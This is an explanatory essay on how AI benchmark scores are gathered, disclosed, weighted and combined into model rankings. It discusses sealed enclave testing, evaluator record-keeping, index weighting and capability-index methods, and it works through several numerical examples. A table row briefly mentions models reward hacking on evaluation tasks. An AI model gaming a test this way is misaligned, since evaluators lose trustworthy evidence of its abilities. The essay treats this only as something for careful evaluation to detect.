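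When a tester's questions and a developer's model are both secret, sharing either one is risky. The questions could leak into a later model's training data if the tester sends them to the developer, and someone could steal the model if the developer sends it to the tester.

Google DeepMind announced a possible solution in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test of a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks, with the Singapore AI Safety Institute, OpenMined, AVERI and MLCommons as partners. The evaluator never sees the model's weights and Google never sees the questions, because both are kept in a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator should be unable to read. Such systems produce a cryptographic proof of the software they are running, which both sides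 can check before handing over anything.

This gives much stronger protection than a contract, and it could have met ARC Prize's objection to testing Fable 5. But the announcement contains no scores, and Flash Lite is one of Google's smaller models, so the pilot does not show that the method works for the strongest ones. The cryptographic proof also reduces the need to trust Google but does not remove it, since the enclave runs on Google's own cloud and the evaluator still relies on the design of the hardware and software.

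A sealed test addresses only one cause of inflated scores. It cannot undo an earlier leak, and a developer can still train its model on similar tasks. Customers may also get a different version of the model from the one tested in the enclave, unless the developer proves that the two are the same. Keeping the questions secret also prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes like those in FrontierMath.

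### What evaluators should disclose

Readers need to know how the evaluator ran a test, whether the test is public or sealed. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for independent testers. It covers existing benchmarks with automatic grading but not agent tests, although many of the same practices apply to them. OpenAI's playbook covers the harness and the budget.

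The network asks evaluators to record:

- the model version, the company hosting it, and whether its safeguards were on
- the prompts, the sampling settings and the reasoning effort
- every setup they tried, including the ones they discarded, and why they chose the final one
- the number of attempts per question, how they combined the attempts, and the uncertainty in the score
- full logs of the model's answers and the grader's decisions

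For a model like Fable 5, the record would also have to show which answers came from a substitute.

To prevent tuning from inflating the score, the network recommends dividing the questions into three groups. The evaluator explores the model's behavior on two to five questions, tunes the setup on 70% to 80% of the benchmark, and calculates the final score from the remaining 20% to 30%. On GPQA Diamond, that leaves only 40 to 59 questions for the final score. A model that scores 90% would then have a standard error of 4 to 5 points, compared with about 2 on the full test. The split prevents inflation from tuning but makes models with similar scores harder to tell apart. The network treats the percentages as a rule of thumb. An evaluator could avoid the larger standard error by tuning on a different set of similar questions.

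The network also wants evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published score and investigate any large difference. This is a good way to catch a faulty host or a wrong setting. But an evaluator who looks for faults only when the score is lower than the developer's, and stops once the two agree, will tend to confirm whatever the developer published. Recording every correction would let readers judge whether this happened.

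Good records would let a reader check some of the six premises behind a ranking much better than others:

| Premise | Records that help | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The score belongs to the named model | Version, host, safeguards and any substitute | Whether the developer has changed the system since |
| The conditions were equivalent | Benchmark version, prompts, settings, harness and grader | Faults on the host's side |
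| Elicitation effort was comparable | All setups tried for each model | How much better each model could still do |
| The gap is larger than chance | Number of attempts and results for each task | Very little |
| The questions are sound and unseen, and preparation was equal | Logs that expose faulty tasks and reward hacking | What each developer trained its model on |
| The benchmarks represent the ability in question | Reasons for choosing them | Whether those reasons are good |

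The guidance is voluntary and addresses independent testers, while most of the numbers in a launch table come from developers.

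## Combining many benchmarks into one order

Even if every score in a launch table were sound, each benchmark would still produce its own ranking of the models. Ranking them overall requires a rule for combining the scores, and the choice of rule can decide which model ranks highest.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* compared it with three other models on ten benchmarks. Anthropic's new model led nine of them, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led AutomationBench. Six of the ten have scores for every model:

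| Benchmark | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1% | 42.8% | 41.1% |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 69.9% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| AutomationBench | 51.4% | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 74.6% | 68.1% | 64.8% |
| OSWorld 2.1 | 89.3% | 79.5% | 81.5% |
| Chartography | 73.4% | 71.0% | 72.5% |
| Average | 68.0% | 61.4% | 62.5% |

Fable 5.2 is clearly first, but second place is much less certain. Astra beats Carbon on three benchmarks and loses to it on the other three. Carbon's average is 1.1 points higher, but without AutomationBench, Astra would lead 65.4% to 64.2%.

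### Weighted averages

The simplest rule is to multiply each score by a weight and add up the results, as Artificial Analysis does for its Intelligence Index. Version 5.0.1 divides the weight equally among four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general ability), which together contain nine tests. FrontierCode 2.0 counts for 15% of the total and AutomationBench for 5%, so a 10-point lead on FrontierCode adds 1.5 points to the index, while the same lead on AutomationBench adds 0.5. Artificial Analysis runs all the tests itself under common conditions, so the index doesn't mix scores from different sources as launch tables do.

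One of the tests, AA-Briefcase, produces an Elo rating (a number calculated from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess) instead of a percentage. Artificial Analysis converts it with the formula

(Elo − 500) / 2000

and limits the result to between 0 and 1. With a weight of 15%, a lead of 100 Elo points is worth 0.75 points on the index. If the formula divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would be worth twice as much, although the official weight would still be 15%. A benchmark's influence therefore depends on how far apart its scores are as well as on its weight. A test on which every model scores between 94% and 96% hardly affects the order.

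An invented example shows how a change of weights can reverse a ranking:

| | Coding | Science | Equal weights | 40% coding, 60% science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 70.0 | 68.0 |
| Model B | 66 | 72 | 69.0 | 69.6 |

A leads by 14 points in coding and trails by 12 in science, so it ranks first whenever coding has more than about 46% (12/26) of the weight. The two sets of weights reflect different users' work, so neither is wrong.

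The same calculation shows how much the November order depends on the weights. Carbon ranks above Astra if AutomationBench has more than about 8.5% of the total weight and the other five benchmarks share the rest equally. Under the same split, Carbon would rank above Fable 5.2 only if AutomationBench had more than about 74%, a weight few people would defend for one test of business workflows.

### Estimating ability and difficulty together

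Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines benchmarks without hand-set weights by adapting item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. Epoch AI and researchers from Google DeepMind described this adaptation in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Google DeepMind funded the paper, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, but the index belongs to Epoch AI.

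Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which controls how quickly scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the model should score 50%.

For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. For three models, the formula predicts these scores:

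| Model | Capability | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 140 | 39% | 24% |
| Y | 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Z | 150 | 59% | 72% |

For X on ARC-AGI, the exponent is 0.21 × 5.4, or 1.13, and 1 / (1 + e^1.13) is 24%. Epoch AI lists 25%, presumably because it used an unrounded slope. Y and Z are 5 points apart in capability, which produces a 10-point gap on WeirdML and a 24-point gap on ARC-AGI.

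Solving the formula for C turns a score s into an estimate of capability:

C = D + ln(s / (1 − s)) / α

Suppose Z has only a WeirdML score, 59%, and a fourth model, W, has only an ARC-AGI score, 63%. The formula puts Z at 150 and W at about 148, but a plain average of the available scores would wrongly rank W above Z.

The slope also determines how precisely a score measures capability. Near the middle of the scale, a 3-point error in a score shifts the capability estimate by about 1.5 points on WeirdML but only 0.6 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is less informative for models far above or below the middle, because they all score close to 100% or 0%.

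Nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance, so Epoch AI estimates them together with the models' capabilities. A benchmark counts as hard if capable models do badly on it, and a model counts as capable if it does well on hard benchmarks. This works because many models have taken several of the same tests, which links all the models and benchmarks. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and reports every other model's capability with a 90% interval.

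Human judgment still affects the result through the choice of benchmarks. If Epoch AI added ten more programming tests, its measure of "general capability" would give more weight to programming skill.

### Missing scores and highest scores

The November table shows how missing scores can distort a comparison. It has no robotics score for Gemini 4 Carbon, while GPT-6 Astra scored only 29.8% on that test. If each model's average included every score it has in the table, Astra's would fall to 57.4% and Carbon's would stay at 62.5%. Carbon's lead would grow from 1.1 points to 5.1, partly because only Astra's average would include the robotics test.

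The ECI accounts for the difficulty of the tests a model has taken, but it needs enough informative results. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90% after adjustment. Other missing scores are left blank, which can bias the ranking if a developer publishes results only on its model's best subjects. Epoch AI acknowledges this risk in its *FAQ* and reduces it by running some benchmarks itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether or not they are favorable.

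Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Before fitting the formula, Epoch AI adjusts scores for guessing, so that random answers count as zero. On a test with four options, a raw score of 70% becomes (70 − 25) / 75, or 60%. Epoch AI also adjusts the top of the scale for known errors in the answer key, as it did for the faulty first version of FrontierMath. If a model has scores on both versions, only the score on the corrected one counts.

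When a model has several scores on the same benchmark, such as from different reasoning efforts or hosts, Epoch AI uses the highest. This makes sense for measuring what a model can do, and it prevents a faulty host or a low effort setting from lowering the model's score. But it does not equalize elicitation effort, and a model that evaluators ran at more settings has more chances of a lucky high score. On WeirdML, the 2.3 points that luck added to the best of five setups in the earlier example would correspond to about one point of capability.

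The rule also cannot supply results from a maximum-effort run that nobody made. Effort can have a large effect on scores. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 gained 23 points on the other index, the Intelligence Index, between its lowest and highest effort settings.

A model's highest scores may also come from different settings on different benchmarks, so its ECI may not correspond to any single system that was tested. Artificial Analysis avoids this by listing each effort setting separately.

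In July 2026, the two indices ranked three leading models in opposite orders. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, the Intelligence Index scored Claude Opus 5 at 61, Claude Fable 5 at 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 59. On the ECI, Sol came first, followed by Fable 5 at 161 and Opus 5 at 159. With gaps this small, neither order is strong evidence about which model is best.

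### Scores from different versions

Artificial Analysis regularly replaces tests that have become too easy or that developers may have trained for. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond in version 4.2 on September 4 because the best models' scores had saturated, and added AA-Briefcase and a test of reading long documents. Version 4.3 soon followed with harder terminal tasks in a different harness, along with AutomationBench. The index scores of existing models fell sharply:

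| Model | Score before version 4.2 | Score on version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62 | 50 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (max) | 62 | 48 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 |

Artificial Analysis published the earlier scores in its September 2 report on Muse Spark 1.3 and the later ones in its announcement of version 4.3. Muse Spark 1.3's score fell again when version 5 came out in October, and Artificial Analysis now lists it at 37. On the newer tests, it is about 21 points behind Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58 on version 5, but someone who compared that 58 with Muse Spark's original 62 would put Muse Spark first.

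The five models in the table kept their order, apart from a tie that the new version broke, but GPT-6 Astra moved up the ranking. On the older index it scored 61.2, according to OpenAI's launch page, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and almost two points below Opus 5. On version 4.3 it scored 53, level with Fable 5.1 at the top and six points above Sol. The new document test probably explains part of the change, since Astra led it with 33.2%, against 28.2% for Sol and 26.2% for Fable 5.1.

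Version changes can also alter the apparent gap between groups of models. IT之家 reports that the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3 and 12 points behind on version 5. This may be because version 5 puts 60% of its weight on tests with private questions or answers, which developers cannot easily train for. But version 5 also has more agent tasks, so the wider gap does not show how much familiar questions raised the older scores.

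For this reason, Raschka (*AA Intelligence Index*, 2026) stores the version and date with every score in a public gallery of model designs, and sorts the models by one version at a time. New benchmarks disrupt the ECI less, because Epoch AI refits all the models together on the same scale. A model's ECI value may still shift slightly when new results arrive, even if nobody has retested it.

### The case for trusting the order

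Quanta Magazine reports that the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a new book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Hardt has studied both their faults and why they have driven progress anyway. He defends them on the grounds that models often keep the same order even when their absolute scores change.

The best historical evidence is the ImageNet replication, in which models scored lower on new pictures but kept their ranking. Researchers had for years chosen designs by their scores on the original pictures, so the leading models might have been just those that best fitted the quirks of that collection. The replication showed that the original ranking was still a good guide to choosing a design.

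A ranking holds when a change affects all the models about equally. The September revision of the Intelligence Index affected the five older models almost equally, lowering their scores by 12 to 14 points. Rankings have also held under some changes of harness, and different benchmarks produce more similar rankings once all the models have had equal practice.

The other argument for a single order is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. If they didn't, a formula with one capability number per model would predict their scores badly. In July 2026, Artificial Analysis added six indices for fields such as law, medicine and engineering to its existing ones for coding and agents. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reports that Fable 5 led all eight, while Claude Opus 4.8 came second in six and GPT-5.5 in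 the other two.

The indices agree partly because they share tests. In the November versions listed in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, all six field indices include AA-Briefcase and the factual test AA-Omniscience, and the legal and finance indices use the same five tests. Arena, the successor to Chatbot Arena, provides more independent evidence because it ranks models by user votes. Fable 5 also led its text, code and agent rankings. The two kinds of ranking agreed less lower down, where OpenAI's best model was only tenth in Arena's text ranking.

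### Equal scores, different answers

Two models with the same score may be good at different things. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared models' answers on MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, and on the 448 questions of the full GPQA. Models with similar accuracy gave different answers to 16% to 66% of the questions. Among models that scored above 60%, the range was 16% to 38% on MMLU-Pro and 17% to 32% on GPQA.

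These figures come from existing collections of answers, some dating from 2024, so the strongest models in the study are well behind today's. Two different wrong answers also count as a disagreement. Suppose two models each answer 70% of the questions correctly and disagree on 30%. Each can then be right where the other is wrong on at most 15% of the questions, for a total of at most 30%. If their mistakes were unrelated, the total would be 42%. A disagreement of 30% is therefore compatible with many of the same questions being hard for both models, which the argument from correlation depends on.

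The remaining differences can still matter more than a few points of accuracy. Yang and Wang simulated a study of a drug's side effects in which an AI model reads patients' records. The true effect was 1.0. A model that was 85% accurate and made random mistakes gave the closest estimate, 0.62. Two models that were about 94% accurate gave 0.37 and 1.43, because their mistakes depended on whether the patient had received the drug.

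Yang and Wang found a similar problem with real data from a trial of a children's reading program. Using human graders' scores, the estimated effect on the children's writing was 0.44. When eight language models graded the same essays, the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. The grades from gpt-oss-120b correlated best with the human ones, at 0.73, but gave only a modest estimate. Gemma-3-27B's estimate was closest to the human one, although its grades had a correlation of only 0.65. A researcher who chose the model with the highest correlation would therefore have picked the wrong one for estimating the program's effect.

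### What users prefer

Rankings by user preference can contradict benchmarks even on how different settings of a single model compare. In 2025, Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* ranked 22 entries using votes by people who compared pairs of answers during ordinary chats. GPT-5 does better on most benchmarks with more reasoning effort, but in this ranking it came 14th at low effort, 19th at medium and 21st at high. OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat, a version without extended reasoning, tied for first.

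These positions are statistically adjusted for the style of the answers. Without the adjustment, low and medium effort tied for 18th place and high effort came 20th, so the evidence that users preferred low effort over medium effort is weaker than the adjusted ranking suggests.

GPT-5's developers had optimized it for programming and agent work, which might explain its low position in a chat ranking. But Scale AI found no convincing improvement when it looked only at prompts about code. It also ran 846 more contests using prompts that annotators wrote specifically to compare GPT-5 with other models. GPT-5 won most of its contests against only one of the 12 opponents, o4-mini.

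The benchmarks may still have been right about GPT-5, because a chat prompt about code is very different from a long software repair with automated tests, and users can prefer an answer without checking whether it is correct. But a ranking by reasoning scores would have badly misled a company choosing a model for a chat service.

### When abilities differ by field

A single ranking suits every user only if each model is at least as good as those below it at everything that matters to them. Fable 5.2 beat Opus 5.5 on all ten benchmarks in the November table, so no choice of weights for those benchmarks could put Opus 5.5 ahead. Most close rivals, like Astra and Carbon, have different strengths. Their order depends on the mix of tasks, whether someone chose that mix for a reason or simply weighted everything equally.

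When version 5 of the Intelligence Index came out, no model led all nine tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had the highest score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, at 67%, but was 12 points behind Opus 5.5 overall. Someone who mostly needed an agent for terminal work would have missed the most relevant result by looking only at the overall ranking.

A total can also hide large differences within a single model. Raschka lists Mistral Large 4 at 26.0 on the index, with about 41 in knowledge work, 19 in coding, 13 in science and 32 in general ability. A model that scored 26 in all four categories would have the same total, but it would score about 15 points lower in knowledge work and 13 points higher in science.

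Separate rankings for each field avoid some of this loss. Epoch AI publishes separate ECI scores for software engineering and mathematics, and Artificial Analysis weights its field indices by how often each skill appears in official US descriptions of jobs in that field. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* goes further and estimates four abilities instead of one for every test-taker, human or AI, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for models and so have no single difficulty that fits both. Four abilities don't automatically produce one order, so anyone who wants one has to decide how much each ability should count.
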